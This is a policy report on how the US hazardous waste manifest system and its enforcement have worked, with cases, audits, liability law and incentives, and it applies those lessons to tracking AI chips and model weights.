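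Stericycle settled in January 2025 for $9.5 million, one of the largest civil penalties in RCRA's history according to EPA's *Stericycle, Inc. RCRA Settlement Summary*. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's court settlement, the company admitted that it had many times failed to deliver all or part of a shipment to the facility named on the manifest. The backdating is an allegation in the complaint, but the allegation is based on the company's own messages.

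EPA (2025) called the case the first court action to enforce the e-Manifest rules. Stericycle submitted more than 500,000 manifests to the database between June 2018 and April 2020, about 48 percent of them after the 30-day limit. More than 91,000 were over 100 days late. The Rancho Cordova plant missed the deadline on over 96 percent of its manifests. A national database makes late manifests easy to count, which was much harder when they were on paper in tens of thousands of filing cabinets. But the database doesn't show whether a receipt is true, and it also has data problems.

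The complaint doesn't identify what started the investigation, but there were many warning signs. At least 15 state inspections between 2012 and 2020 had found Stericycle's transfer facilities keeping waste longer than the ten days the rules allow. The manifest worked to the extent that customers noticed missing copies and repeatedly complained to Stericycle. But the law also required customers to report to regulators, and Stericycle's staff worried in writing about what would happen if customers started doing so. This suggests many customers had not reported, more than 30 years after GAO found the same reluctance.

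### What inspectors find at large generators

Regulators know large generators best, and EPA expects inspectors to visit 20 percent of them in each state every year, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026). At that pace, inspectors would reach every large generator within five years. The 20 percent target is double the 1983 national target for generators.

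Between 2020 and 2024, EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large generators, or 81 percent, according to Inspector General figures reported by Borst (2026) in *Watchdog*. The pandemic accounts for part of the shortfall. From March 2020 to February 2021, state programmes carried out 47 percent fewer inspections of large generators than in the year before, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Authorized State Hazardous Waste Program Inspections and Operations Were Impacted* (2021).

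Inspectors found violations at 4,661 of the sites they visited, or 85 percent. Registered companies routinely break the rules even in the best-supervised part of the system, so an inspector can't treat a site's records as reliable just because the company is registered and files them. The figure doesn't show how many large generators dump waste, because a missing label counts the same as a missing drum, and inspections have traditionally concentrated on labels, containers and paperwork.

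### The case for the manifest

Prosecutions are a poor measure of how much dumping the manifest prevents. Illinois's compliance monitoring chief told GAO that the system was meant to deter illegal disposal more than to detect it, and GAO accepted that it might deter some. If the generator expects a signed copy back, a driver who dumps the load has to forge one or hope that nobody checks, and either is riskier than dumping an unrecorded load.

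No one has measured this effect, though, and there was no good estimate of illegal dumping either before or after 1980. Even within Illinois, one official guessed that only 1 or 2 percent of generators and transporters dumped illegally, while an assistant attorney general believed there was as much dumping as before the rules, but better hidden.

The best evidence in the manifest's favour comes from large generators. Hammitt and Reuter considered it a valuable way for these companies to monitor their transporters, even if the state never looked at the forms. Large companies generally complied, and about a fifth of those in one survey treated some waste as hazardous even when EPA didn't require it. But large generators in the Massachusetts survey said that they complied mostly out of good citizenship and concern for their image, and that they didn't think the threat of enforcement was great.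 If that is true, much of the paperwork recorded good behaviour that would have happened anyway.

The manifest was more clearly useful once investigators had a suspect. Luminaire's false certificates fooled its customers for years, but they were also signed false statements sent by mail. The company was convicted of mail fraud, and Miller's co-defendant, Joseph Miller, was convicted of falsifying documents. Without the forms, prosecutors would have had to rely much more on proving what happened to each load of ballasts.

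### Coverage and independence

Three-quarters of the cases in the GAO sample involved generators operating outside the system, so better forms would have made no difference. The search that worked, in Los Angeles County, used employment records that companies had filed for another purpose. Private companies sometimes had better lists than the government. Hammitt and Reuter found a waste collection firm with 30 percent more dry cleaners among its Californian customers than the state knew existed. Any register that relies on people to sign up will be most complete for those with the least to hide.

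Failures of independence were rarer in the sample, and EPA had considered a partial remedy for them in 1980. Generators would have notified the receiving facility before a shipment, so the facility would notice if it never arrived. EPA dropped the idea because it expected most generators to deal directly with the facility anyway. When GAO asked the largest commercial facility in each of the four states, three said that 45 to 60 percent of their generators instead paid the transporter for both transport and disposal. The transporter was then the main link between the two parties who were supposed to check on it, and it could keep the disposal fee if it dumped the load.

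New Jersey planned a different check. Each receiving facility would list the manifest number of every load it had received during the year, and the state would compare the list with its own copies of the manifests. This would expose a forged receipt because the facility would have no record of the load. GAO thought this could work, although it would miss shipments to other states and might take a year or more to reveal a problem.

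Both checks work only if the receiving facility is honest and separate from the transporter. Luminaire was both the transporter and the receiving facility, so an advance notice would have gone to the company committing the fraud, which would also have written the annual list. An outsider would have had to count the ballasts that reached Plymouth to show that Luminaire's manifests were false.

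## Broken links and bad data: mixing, re-shipment and the e-Manifest database

Luminaire's employees lied on its manifests. Honest companies can also lose track of waste if a load changes form on the way or someone miscopies the record.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Manifesting Requirements on Hazardous Waste Generators* (1997) examined whether the manifest gave enough assurance that waste reached a permitted facility, and concluded that nobody knew how well it worked. It also found that the paper trail could break without any violation of the law when a transporter combined loads, a facility rejected a load, residue stayed behind in a container, or a facility shipped out what was left after treatment.

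### Two generators, one tanker

Suppose the trucking company that collects the Ohio factory's twenty drums of solvent has also collected ten drums, weighing 4,000 pounds, from a print shop. At a transfer facility, staff pump the contents of all thirty drums into a tanker. Federal rules allow this if the wastes are compatible, and a 1990 EPA memo described it as routine.

Under the rules the auditors reviewed, the paperwork depended on the solvents' official shipping descriptions. If these matched, the trucking company could amend one manifest to show the new volume or leave both unchanged. If it left both unchanged, the incinerator would receive 12,000 pounds of liquid in a tanker, with two manifests that together described thirty drums. An employee would sign both, and each generator would get back a form that seemed to show its own drums had arrived.

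Suppose only 11,000 pounds arrive. The load is about 8 percent short, under the 10 percent that would count as significant. If all the missing solvent came from the print shop, a quarter of the print shop's waste has disappeared. That would have been a significant discrepancy if the print shop's waste had traveled in its own tanker, but it falls within the tolerance when the factory's solvent is in the same tanker.

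If the shipping descriptions differed, the trucking company had to start a new manifest for the mixture. The incinerator signed all three forms and returned the originals to the factory and the print shop. It returned the new form, the only one that described the tanker's actual contents, to the trucking company. The company didn't have to tell either generator about the mixing or write the old manifest numbers on the new form. Anyone who added up the three forms without knowing they were linked would count 24,000 pounds of waste, twice the real amount.

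Once someone opens the drums, the factory's signed statement that it packed and labelled them properly is of little use, although the factory is still liable for the contents. Mixing also makes deliberate cheating easier to hide. A New York State police official told the auditors about hazardous waste that someone had blended with fuel oil in New Jersey and sold to New York City as fuel.

New York had tried to regulate transfer facilities itself. A trade association challenged the state's rules under a federal law that lets the Department of Transportation override state transport rules that differ from its own. The department was still considering the challenge when the auditors wrote.

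### Rejected loads, sludge and ash

A receiving facility that rejected a load after signing for it could send the waste anywhere, without contacting the generator or citing the original manifest on the new one. The generator would still have a copy signed by the first facility, such as an incinerator, even though the waste might be in another state.

Container residue was a smaller version of this problem. When staff empty a drum, sludge can stick to the bottom and sides, and sometimes it makes up a significant part of the load. The drum then has to go to another facility for cleaning, and EPA had no clear procedure for the paperwork.

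Treatment also leaves residue. Incinerator ash can still be hazardous if it contains certain metals. An incinerator without a disposal permit had to ship the ash elsewhere under a new manifest, which did not refer to the waste it had burned.

The auditors recommended that every new manifest for re-shipped waste list the original generators and manifest numbers, and that transporters get the generator's consent before mixing anything. EPA officials worried about paperwork, which the White House wanted to cut by 25 percent. The auditors replied that companies were already filling in the new manifests, so copying a number onto them would need no extra paper, and that transporters could get consent through a phone call or a line in a contract.

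EPA fixed about half of this. Its 2005 manifest rule set procedures for tracking rejected waste and container residues, according to *Hazardous Waste Management System* (2005), a fact sheet from the Army Corps of Engineers' HTRW Center of Expertise. The new form took effect in September 2006. The eCFR's *Standards Applicable to Transporters of Hazardous Waste* now requires the original manifest to show the new manifest's number if a facility rejects part of a load while the driver is still there. The same applies if a drum has too much sludge left in it. A committee EPA convened to negotiate manifest changes had agreed on how to handle both situations before the auditors reported, which probably helped.

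Tracing mixed loads and treatment residues still appears to be an unresolved problem. A transporter that mixes wastes with different shipping descriptions in one container must follow the rules for generators. A rule that EPA published in November 2016 also requires transporters that consolidate waste into containers of 119 gallons or less to mark those containers with the words "Hazardous Waste" and the waste codes. This covers an ordinary drum but not a tanker, and even on a drum the waste codes don't identify the generator.

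For the tanker, the auditors' remedy would have required someone only to copy two numbers. Ash is harder to trace because an incinerator may burn waste from many generators in a week. A complete list of sources for one truckload of ash could run to hundreds of manifest numbers and still not show whose metal was in it. An AI manifest would need a rule for similar cases, such as chips that a reseller builds into servers or a model that a developer derives from another model.

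### What auditors found in the database

e-Manifest finally gave EPA every manifest in one place. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's e-Manifest System* (August 2026) examined the data for 2022 through 2024. The manifests contained about 356,000 different identification numbers for generators, and about 40 percent of them were invalid. About half of the 1,300 numbers for receiving facilities were also invalid. Some 800 manifests recorded more than 1,000 tons of waste, which no shipping container can hold, and four of those recorded close to a million tons.

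The problem of invalid numbers is smaller than the figures suggest. Manifests with an invalid generator number accounted for only about 1 percent of the tonnage, and those with an invalid facility number for less than 1 percent, the trade publication Waste Dive reported. Many of the invalid generator numbers came from very small generators, which federal law mostly exempts from the manifest. Waste companies often use the form for them anyway, according to state waste officials. EPA's *e-Manifest Data Quality* (2022), a presentation to state regulators, describes forms on which someone had typed "VSQG", the abbreviation for a very small generator, instead of the number. Sometimes the paper original had a valid number on it.

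An invalid EPA number can still cause trouble for the generator, because most generators now have to use that number to find their completed manifests in the database. If someone mistypes it, the manifest may never show up in the generator's account, and a load that arrived safely will look overdue.

Wrong units do much more damage to the totals. A ton is 2,000 pounds, so entering tons instead of pounds overstates the waste by a factor of 2,000. The factory's 8,000 pounds of solvent would become 16 million pounds. The four largest entries alone would add nearly four million tons of waste that doesn't exist. Facilities reported shipping 12.7 million tons off site in all of 1991, according to the 1997 audit. For a regulator using the database to estimate how much waste moves around the country, those four typing errors therefore matter more than the 140,000 bad identification numbers.

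Tracking numbers can also be wrong. EPA estimated in 2022 that about 5 percent of the manifests submitted as both typed data and a scanned image had a different number in each. This can stop another company from submitting the manifest that the wrong number belongs to until EPA staff correct the error by hand. The database also helped EPA discover, in spring 2021, that thousands of manifests in circulation came from a printer it hadn't approved. Staff thought this might have been happening unnoticed before 2018.

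Bad identification numbers were a problem before the e-Manifest database existed. In the 1990s, EPA inspectors went to an address that its records listed as a hazardous waste facility and found an ice cream stand. A company that moves needs a new number, but the auditors heard that generators didn't always understand this. EPA's forms also didn't ask companies to report closures.

An auditor can find all of these errors from a desk. A million-ton truckload is obviously wrong, but a database entry of 300 pounds for a drum that weighed 400 looks normal. In 1997, the auditors suggested borrowing a method from the Internal Revenue Service, which thoroughly audited a random sample of tax returns and could therefore estimate that about 80 percent of taxpayers complied. EPA had nothing comparable for manifests.

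Corrections have been slow. A rule published in July 2024 gives companies 30 days to correct a manifest after a regulator asks them to. EPA's *e-Manifest Rulemakings and Policies* explains that states can't enforce this requirement until they have adopted the rule and EPA has authorised them. By May 2025, EPA hadn't authorised any. The auditors also recommended setting a maximum volume for each type of container and checking entries against it. Eight years after the database opened, EPA has set the maximums and the database flags entries that exceed them, but EPA still has further checks to add.

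### Why going digital did not help quickly

Most of the errors came from having to copy paper forms into the database. Little of the system was electronic in any useful sense, according to EPA's breakdown of all manifests submitted up to January 24, 2022.

| How the manifest reached the database | Number | Share | Who typed in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed data with a scanned image | 5,231,281 | 82.1% | The receiving facility |
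| Scanned image only | 890,601 | 14.0% | EPA's processing centre |
| Paper form sent by post | 227,206 | 3.6% | EPA's processing centre |
| Electronic manifest | 22,798 | 0.4% | Nobody had to retype it |

EPA wanted receiving facilities to submit at least 75 percent of their manifests electronically by 2022. In September 2024 the figure was below 0.5 percent, according to an audit of the system's finances by the EPA Office of Inspector General (2026). The number of electronic manifests rose between 2019 and 2024, but they never reached 0.5 percent of a year's total.

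Paper manifests lasted partly because companies could keep using them. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System* (2014), the rule that authorised electronic manifests, let users opt out and leave the receiving facility to submit the paper form. A generator that wanted to go electronic also needed a transporter and a receiving facility that had done the same. Even EPA, which produces a lot of hazardous waste through the clean-ups it leads, did not require electronic manifests for that waste until October 2024, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal evaluation unit.

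Cost was another reason. Waste Dive reported that the Environmental Technology Council, which represents large waste companies such as WM and Clean Harbors, put the cost of upgrading for e-Manifest at between $1 million for a small operator and $3.85 million for a large one. Much of that money has already gone into systems that produce typed data and a scan. EPA has lowered the fee for this kind of submission for 2026 and 2027, reasoning that facilities will spend the savings on going fully electronic. They might, but the discount also makes it cheaper to keep using paper.

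EPA also tried to make signing easier. A secure electronic signature normally requires some proof of the signer's identity. In 2020, EPA introduced Quick Sign, which dropped the identity check and challenge questions for generators, transporters and the receiving facility's first signature. EPA then let registered colleagues sign for workers in the field, and is now considering letting drivers sign by text message without an account.

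This probably didn't make electronic signatures weaker than ink, since nobody checks identity when a driver signs a clipboard, and forgers have exploited that. But electronic signatures could have been considerably stronger than ink, and EPA gave up part of that advantage to attract users, most of whom never switched. That was a reasonable risk when so few people were signing electronically, but it means that switching to electronic manifests would, on its own, do little to prevent forged receipts.

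### The proposal to end paper manifests

In March 2026, EPA proposed requiring electronic manifests for every shipment that starts at least 24 months after a final rule. Paper manifests would be allowed only in limited circumstances while the database is down, according to EPA's *e-Manifest Quarterly Webinar* (2026). The agency expects the change to save $26.4 million to $28.5 million a year. It had earlier estimated that widespread adoption would save more than $50 million.

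The proposal would also require companies that produce PCB waste, as Luminaire's customers did, to register with the database. EPA estimates that only about half of these companies have registered so far.

The Environmental Technology Council objected that the law doesn't require EPA to create a mandatory, fully paperless system or to ban scanned forms. It also said the change would be difficult for small generators and for anyone with a poor internet connection. EPA relies on a clause in the 2012 e-Manifest law that lets it make whatever rules are necessary to ease the move from paper to electronic manifests. It is debatable whether that clause allows EPA to make the move mandatory.

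Two environmental groups, Earthjustice and California Communities Against Toxics, supported the change but asked EPA for more. They wanted public access to the data in real time instead of after 90 days, and prompt corrections instead of a 30-day window, since both delays date from when manifests were on paper. They also wanted transporters to keep backup copies of the manifest, which firefighters might need after a crash. They warned EPA not to expect a smooth switch from companies that had never used the system.

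State waste officials supported electronic manifests too, mainly to improve the data, but doubted that users would be ready in 24 months. The law firm Mitchell Williams' *ASTSWMO Comments on US EPA Proposal to Sunset Paper Manifests* summarises their concerns, which include the extra work for states that have to issue identification numbers. In September 2025, EPA's own advisory board had asked for a longer timetable. But after eight years of voluntary adoption, the electronic share was still below 1 percent, and a few more years without a deadline seem unlikely to change much.

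The comment period closed on May 4, 2026. EPA's regulatory agenda indicates that a final rule could come in January 2027, in which case paper manifests would end in early 2029 at the earliest.

Some ink signatures would remain even then, because generators could still use hybrid manifests. At present, the generator signs a printout, which is the only copy with its signature, and EPA requires it to keep that copy for three years. The signed statement of what is in the drums therefore stays with the company that made the statement. State officials liked the idea of putting the signed copy in the database but thought requiring generators to upload it would be too burdensome.

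Ending paper manifests would remove most of the retyping, and EPA would learn of a shipment when it left instead of after it arrived. But this change wouldn't link the tanker to the thirty drums. To do that, EPA would have to add a field for the original manifest numbers and require transporters to fill it in, a requirement that is much easier to enforce in software than on a paper form.

### A database worth breaking into

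On June 21, 2018, nine days before e-Manifest opened, the EPA Office of Inspector General published an urgent warning about the system's security, *To Minimize Risk of Environmental Harm, the Security Categorization of Electronic Manifest* (2018). The report said that a breach of the system's information on hazardous materials could help terrorists or other criminals, and that EPA should reconsider how sensitive it had judged the data to be. EPA and the Inspector General's office were still exchanging formal responses in June 2020.

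The public can see most of the data after 90 days, so an intruder would mainly gain information about recent shipments. The database holds little of that now, because a paper manifest reaches it only after the waste has arrived. If every manifest were electronic, the database would list the loads on the road at any moment, with their contents and destinations. A regulator looking for a missing truck needs that information, but a hijacker could use it too. Publishing the data in real time, as the environmental groups asked, would let a hijacker see it without breaking into the database. Few people want to steal spent solvent, but more would want to steal AI chips, so a live list of chip locations would be riskier.

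### Waste that crosses the border

A national database also provides little information about what happens abroad, and for years EPA had trouble tracking shipments entering the US. US facilities were receiving about 90,000 tons of hazardous waste a year from at least eight countries, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Does Not Effectively Control or Monitor Imports of Hazardous Waste* (2015). The auditors concluded that EPA couldn't confirm that all of it reached its destination, or tell whether any had gone missing.

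EPA had two sets of records that should have agreed. One EPA office collected import manifests, and another compiled the reports that large generators and receiving facilities file every two years. For 2009, the manifests covered less than half of the waste in the reports. For 2011, the auditors found 35 facilities that had reported imports but not sent in manifests, and 23 that had sent in manifests but not reported imports. EPA hadn't known about any of these mismatches because nobody had compared the two lists. Even within the 2011 reports, receiving facilities recorded 90,000 tons of imports and generators only 3,000, although the two totals should have matched.

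Foreign shippers generally need EPA's consent in advance, and the receiving facility must send EPA the consent letter with the manifest. In a sample of 211 import manifests, 59 percent came without a letter or an acceptable substitute. Some of these may have been legitimate, since waste from American-owned factories in Mexico doesn't need consent. But in those cases the facility was supposed to send an explanation, and EPA wasn't checking. Some shipments had taken more than two months to cross the United States.

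EPA staff blamed RCRA, which gives the agency explicit power over exports but doesn't mention stopping imports. As a result, customs officers let hazardous waste into the country without checking for EPA's consent. The auditors only partly accepted this explanation. EPA could have penalised American facilities that failed to send in manifests, but had never done so. It could also have asked customs to order a suspect load back to the port within 30 days of entry. The auditors recommended that EPA ask Congress for explicit authority over imports, and EPA agreed.

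The record-keeping has improved since then. Import manifests now go into e-Manifest, and in January 2022 EPA moved its import and export tracking system into the same software. Export manifests followed only on December 1, 2025. The transporter signs and dates the manifest to show when an export left the country or reached the port. EPA's jurisdiction ends there, so what happens to the waste afterwards depends on foreign companies and governments. US export rules are meant to prevent AI chips from being diverted, so for chips the most important part of the journey would begin at that point.

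## Who has reason to keep an honest record: liability, cost and value

A missing receipt is useful only if somebody has a reason to follow it up. Waste generators have a reason because Congress kept them liable for their waste after it leaves their site. But lawful disposal costs money, so generators and the hauliers they hire also have a reason to cheat.

### Liability that follows the waste

RCRA lets the government sue companies whose waste may endanger health or the environment, even if the waste is now on someone else's land. In *United States v. Conservation Chemical Co.* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri held that companies sued under this part of the Act are jointly and severally liable unless the harm can be divided. If it can't be divided, the government can collect the whole bill from any one company, which must then try to recover shares from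 the others.

The 1980 Superfund law, which covers contaminated sites, goes further by holding liable anyone who "by contract, agreement, or otherwise arranged for disposal" of a hazardous substance, as government lawyers Clement, McKeown and colleagues quoted it in *Chemtura Can. Co./Cie v. United States*. EPA's *Superfund Liability* explains that this liability is joint and several, retroactive (it covers acts from before 1980) and strict (a company can't escape it by showing that it was careful or followed industry standards).

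Suppose the incinerator that took the Ohio factory's solvent goes bankrupt and leaves leaking tanks that cost $10 million to clean up. The incinerator's manifests show that it received 10,000 tons of waste, 40 of them from the factory. If everyone pays by weight, the factory owes 0.4 percent, or $40,000. If the factory is the only identifiable company that can still pay, it could owe the full $10 million. The factory's own manifests prove that it used the site, but it needs the other generators' manifests to reduce its bill.

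Shipping records matter so much because courts don't require the government to trace the chemicals. In *U.S. v. Monsanto Co* (Fourth Circuit, 1988), the government sued three generators over waste at a South Carolina site. It had to show that a company's waste went to the site and that similar substances were found there, but not whose drum had leaked. In the Missouri case, the court postponed deciding whether certain generators had shipped waste to the site. A signed manifest would be strong evidence that they had.

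Companies also sue each other over these bills. In *The Ninth Ave. Remedial Group v. Fiberbond Corp* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, 1996), a group of corporations sought contributions from many others that had allegedly sent waste to the same dump. That dump took the waste in the 1970s, before the federal manifest existed, so there were no federal forms showing how much each company had sent. For waste shipped since 1980, the evidence should be much better. Dividing bills is the manifest's strongest use because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time, and companies can still use a form 20 years later even if nobody read it in the year of the shipment.

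Fear of these bills changed how some companies behaved. *Economic Incentives to Encourage Hazardous Waste Minimization and Safe Disposal* (Belzer and Nichols, 1988) describes a car-parts maker, Davidson Rubber, that charged its own production departments $188 for every drum of hazardous waste, apparently based on what an earlier clean-up had cost it. The computer company Digital Equipment estimated that potential liability doubled the true cost of disposal. Hammitt and Reuter heard of large companies that had jointly investigated hauliers, and of others that had stopped using outside firms and handled their waste themselves.

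But liability can punish good record-keeping. Belzer and Nichols pointed out that a company that complies leaves a paper trail linking it to the problem site, while one that dumps its drums in a ravine leaves none. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose, and small companies reach that limit sooner. The threat of liability is therefore greatest for large companies with good records, which were already the most likely to obey the rules.

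### What a false manifest is worth

In 1997, the EPA Office of Inspector General reported that regulated disposal cost up to 31 times as much per ton for hazardous waste as for ordinary waste. This high price encourages companies to produce less hazardous waste. A Dow Chemical plant in California, for example, cut its use of one solvent by 80 percent and saved up to $8 million a year. But the high price also creates a market for people who will dispose of the waste illegally.

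New York detectives once posed as illegal dumpers and offered to take toxic waste for $40 a barrel. According to a Hoover Institution essay, they met so much competition that they had to lower their price, and one customer said it was used to getting a forged manifest from other dumpers. Legal disposal would have cost an average of $568 a barrel. The essay also reports an estimate that state bans on used oil disposal increased illegal dumping of the oil by 28 percent. That estimate is better evidence that people respond to price than anecdotes are.

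For some small businesses, the saving from illegal disposal decides whether they survive. A waste haulier told Hammitt and Reuter that legal disposal might take $200 a month from a small dry cleaner earning $2,000. A small metal-cleaning firm with similar earnings might have to pay $2,000, about all it earned. In a trade like that, an honest firm can't compete unless nearly all its rivals are honest too. This helps explain why generators were, as EPA told GAO, unwilling to report a cheap haulier.

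A haulier paid for both transport and disposal has a reason to dump the waste and keep the disposal fee, which came to more than $7,000 for 78 barrels in one case that GAO reviewed. GAO suggested that generators pay the receiving facility separately.

#### The Gilstrap case

In January 2017, a dry cleaner in Honolulu needed to get rid of 35 drums of perchloroethylene, a toxic cleaning solvent. Its regional manager hired Anthony Gilstrap to take them for $15,000, less than half of what legitimate companies had quoted, according to the trade magazine Waste Today. Gilstrap moved the drums to his own warehouse, which had no permit, and used no manifest. He forged one showing that he had shipped them to Oregon only after officials asked about the drums, according to the Justice Department's *Man Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*.

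Someone who cares only about money will cheat if the gain is larger than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. The break-even chance of getting caught is the gain divided by the penalty. The dry cleaner stood to save at least $15,000, and Gilstrap could make at most $15,000, before his own costs. He received 63 months in prison, but that sentence also covered possession of a stolen gun. The table shows the break-even chance for several penalties, using the illustrative assumption that Gilstrap would have paid $5,000 to avoid a month in prison.

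| Who is deciding | Gain | Assumed penalty | Break-even chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cleaner, facing a $50,000 fine | $15,000 | $50,000 | 30% |
| Dry cleaner, facing total costs of $500,000 | $15,000 | $500,000 | 3% |
| Gilstrap, counting half the sentence | $15,000 | $157,500 | About 10% |
| Gilstrap, counting the whole sentence | $15,000 | $315,000 | About 5% |

Nobody knows the chance of getting caught, but it was probably low for a business of this size. State and federal authorities carried out 20,764 hazardous waste inspections in 1995, according to the Hoover Institution essay, and the country had more than 100,000 small generators. Even if inspectors had visited only small generators, they would have reached only about one in five, and inspectors often miss illegal disposal. At those odds, a $50,000 fine wouldn't have made it cheaper to be honest.

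Doubling the penalty halves the break-even chance, but Belzer and Nichols doubted that raising penalties works in practice. A huge fine deters only people who could pay it, and courts become less likely to impose a penalty as it gets more severe. The dry cleaner's manager, who had accepted the suspiciously low price, pleaded guilty and got probation.

Forging the manifest was a separate and much easier decision. By then Gilstrap already had the drums and officials were asking questions, so a false form may have seemed to add little risk, but it named a destination that investigators could check and gave prosecutors another charge. The dry cleaner's owner had also produced a false manifest.

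### "Delivered" and "still here"

The lies in these cases arise because hazardous waste has negative value. Its owner pays to get rid of it, so the usual lie is that it has been delivered. AI chips and model weights have positive value. Someone who diverts a chip wants to keep or sell it, so the usual lie is that the chip is still where it should be.

This helps with simple theft, because a customer who has paid for a crate of chips will complain within days if it doesn't arrive, while a factory may prefer not to know what happened to its solvent. Exception reports are therefore less necessary for chips than for waste when the loss is a simple theft.

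Diversion with the buyer's help is much harder to catch. If a reseller lawfully buys chips for $30,000 each and sells them to a barred buyer for $45,000, it makes $15,000 a chip. Every delivery arrives, the manufacturer is paid, and the barred buyer gets its chips, so nobody involved has a reason to report the diversion. The profit on one chip also equals the total Gilstrap was paid to take away 35 drums.

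One honest signature can confirm that a chip was delivered, but the chip can be moved afterwards, so a receipt from March is weak evidence of where it is in October. Dumped waste also tends to be noticed, and most of the tips in GAO's cases came from outsiders who had come across it. A diverted chip sits in a locked data centre whose operator wants to protect it, so mainly insiders would be able to report it.

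Once chips wear out and lose their value, an owner might falsely record a batch as destroyed and sell it instead, much as Luminaire did with its customers' ballasts.

A developer can truthfully report that it still has its model weights even after a thief has copied them. A developer that keeps its weights private has a strong commercial reason to guard them, since a rival could use a stolen copy without paying for the training. It has much less reason to report a theft honestly, because the news could frighten customers and invite lawsuits.

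### Who pays when a chip or a model goes astray

When a reseller diverts a chip to a barred user, the harm falls mostly on the public, through whatever that user does with it, whereas theft harms the chip's owner. US law makes the people who handled a diverted chip answer for some of the harm, but the first seller often avoids liability.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The government can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars if that is larger. A company that exports without a required licence can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know it was breaking the law. But a manufacturer that sells lawfully to an American customer generally isn't liable for a later owner's smuggling unless it knew what was planned or ignored clear signs.

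For the reseller in the example, a penalty of twice the $45,000 price would be $90,000 a chip, so the break-even chance of getting caught is one in six. Larger orders don't change this because the gain and the penalty grow together. The calculation no longer applies if the reseller is a shell company. On 1,000 chips the company would make $15 million and owe up to $90 million if caught, but it may have almost nothing to pay with if its owners have already moved the money out. Only a penalty on the owners themselves, such as prison, would then deter them.

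The knowledge requirement gives manufacturers a reason not to ask too many questions, and perhaps a reason to oppose a chip manifest. A manufacturer notified that 200 chips are missing can no longer say it had no warning when the same customer orders more. Belzer and Nichols saw a similar problem in waste, where keeping good records made a company easier to hold liable.

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, fills little of the gap for chips. A victim would normally have to show that the seller was careless and that this led to the injury, even though a smuggler and then a user committed crimes in between. Courts often find that such crimes break the causal link between the carelessness and the injury, unless they were foreseeable. A claim over stolen weights could be stronger, because a developer with poor security can easily foresee a theft. But American law seems not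 to have settled whether the developer would have to pay for what the thief then did.

Extending Superfund's present rule to chips wouldn't make it cover chip sellers. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that the oil company Shell hadn't arranged for disposal by selling a pesticide that leaked during deliveries. The Justice Department had argued that Shell had done so because it knew its transactions would directly result in disposals of a hazardous substance. The Court disagreed because Shell was selling a useful product, and knowing about the leaks didn't mean it intended to dispose of anything. A chip manufacturer's position is much closer to Shell's than to the Ohio factory's, so holding it responsible for where its chips go after the sale would take a new law.

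### Ways to make honesty pay

#### Strict liability for the first seller

Congress could make a manufacturer pay a fixed sum for each of its chips found with a barred user, however careful the manufacturer had been. Leading chip designers are few, rich and easy to find, and they choose their customers. This liability would give them the same reason to vet resellers that large generators of hazardous waste have to vet hauliers.

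Legislators would have to decide whether a signed record of the sale ends the manufacturer's liability. If the liability passes to the buyer, as in Belfield's chain of custody, a manufacturer could protect itself by selling to a shell company. If the manufacturer stays liable alongside the buyer, as under Superfund, it has to pay for what strangers do years after the sale. The second rule is harsher but more likely to work, at least for the first few transfers, when the manufacturer still has some influence over the buyer.

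It would also make sellers too cautious. Hammitt and Reuter found that some generators sent harmless waste to hazardous waste facilities to be safe, which pushed up prices and gave everyone else more reason to dump. Chip manufacturers might similarly refuse small or foreign customers with legitimate uses for the chips, and some of those customers would turn to smugglers. Manufacturers might also keep their chips and rent out computing time instead, much as large generators took their waste handling in-house. There would be fewer transfers to track, but a few companies would control even more of the world's computing power.

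#### Deposits and bonds

A refundable deposit shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. The Hoover Institution essay proposes charging companies a deposit on the ingredients of hazardous waste, such as fresh solvent, and refunding it when they document legal treatment. A company that dumps the waste loses its deposit even if no inspector finds the waste. Similarly, a chip buyer could pay a deposit at purchase, get it back after retiring the chip under supervision, and lose it if the buyer can't show the chip to an inspector.

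To deter the reseller in the example, the deposit would have to exceed the $15,000 profit on each chip. On 100,000 chips that comes to $1.5 billion. At 5 percent interest, tying up that money would cost an honest buyer $75 million a year. A bond would be cheaper, since the buyer would pay only a premium to an insurer, which would pay the government if chips went missing. Waste law already has similar requirements. California required hazardous waste transporters to carry at least $600,000 of liability insurance when GAO studied it, and receiving facilities must show they can pay for accidents.

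Securing money in advance has an advantage over taking away a company's licence, because the money is still there if the company disappears. Illinois refused to renew the licence of one transporter convicted of illegal disposal, but GAO found that the owner had reopened under a new name and received another permit.

Belzer and Nichols modelled a deposit scheme for used oil and concluded that it probably wouldn't be worth its costs, though one for more dangerous wastes might be. Chips look more promising on this point because they are expensive enough to justify some handling costs. But a barred buyer that badly wants chips could cover the lost deposit by paying $60,000 instead of $45,000, so a deposit works like a tax on smuggling and has to rise with the black-market price. A deposit wouldn't work for weights, because a holder could sell a copy, show the inspector the original and collect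 the refund. Insurers might not do much checking either, since Hammitt and Reuter thought they had neither the expertise nor a strong incentive to supervise waste generators.

#### Rewards for informants

If insiders are the most likely to know about diverted chips, it makes sense to pay them for tips. GAO found that tips had exposed nearly all the waste cases it examined. California had authorised rewards of 10 percent of the fines collected, up to $5,000, and New Jersey offered half of the penalty. Neither programme was running when GAO reported, so GAO had no results to assess.

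The size of the reward would matter much more for chips. A reseller that diverts 100 chips in the example makes $1.5 million and could spend part of it on keeping an employee quiet. California's $5,000 reward would be too small to compete with that. New Jersey's half share of a $9 million penalty would be $4.5 million, three times the reseller's profit. But an informant promised a share of the penalty gets nothing if a shell company never pays, so the government would need a separate fund for rewards. An informant abroad might also risk prison for helping the United States.

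Agencies need staff to investigate tips. Hammitt and Reuter reported that most tips about waste were of low quality and that many agencies were overwhelmed by them. Between fiscal years 1982 and 1984, EPA had the resources to investigate only 70 of 240 allegations that it thought had good potential for criminal prosecution. A large reward would bring in more tips, both low-quality and promising.

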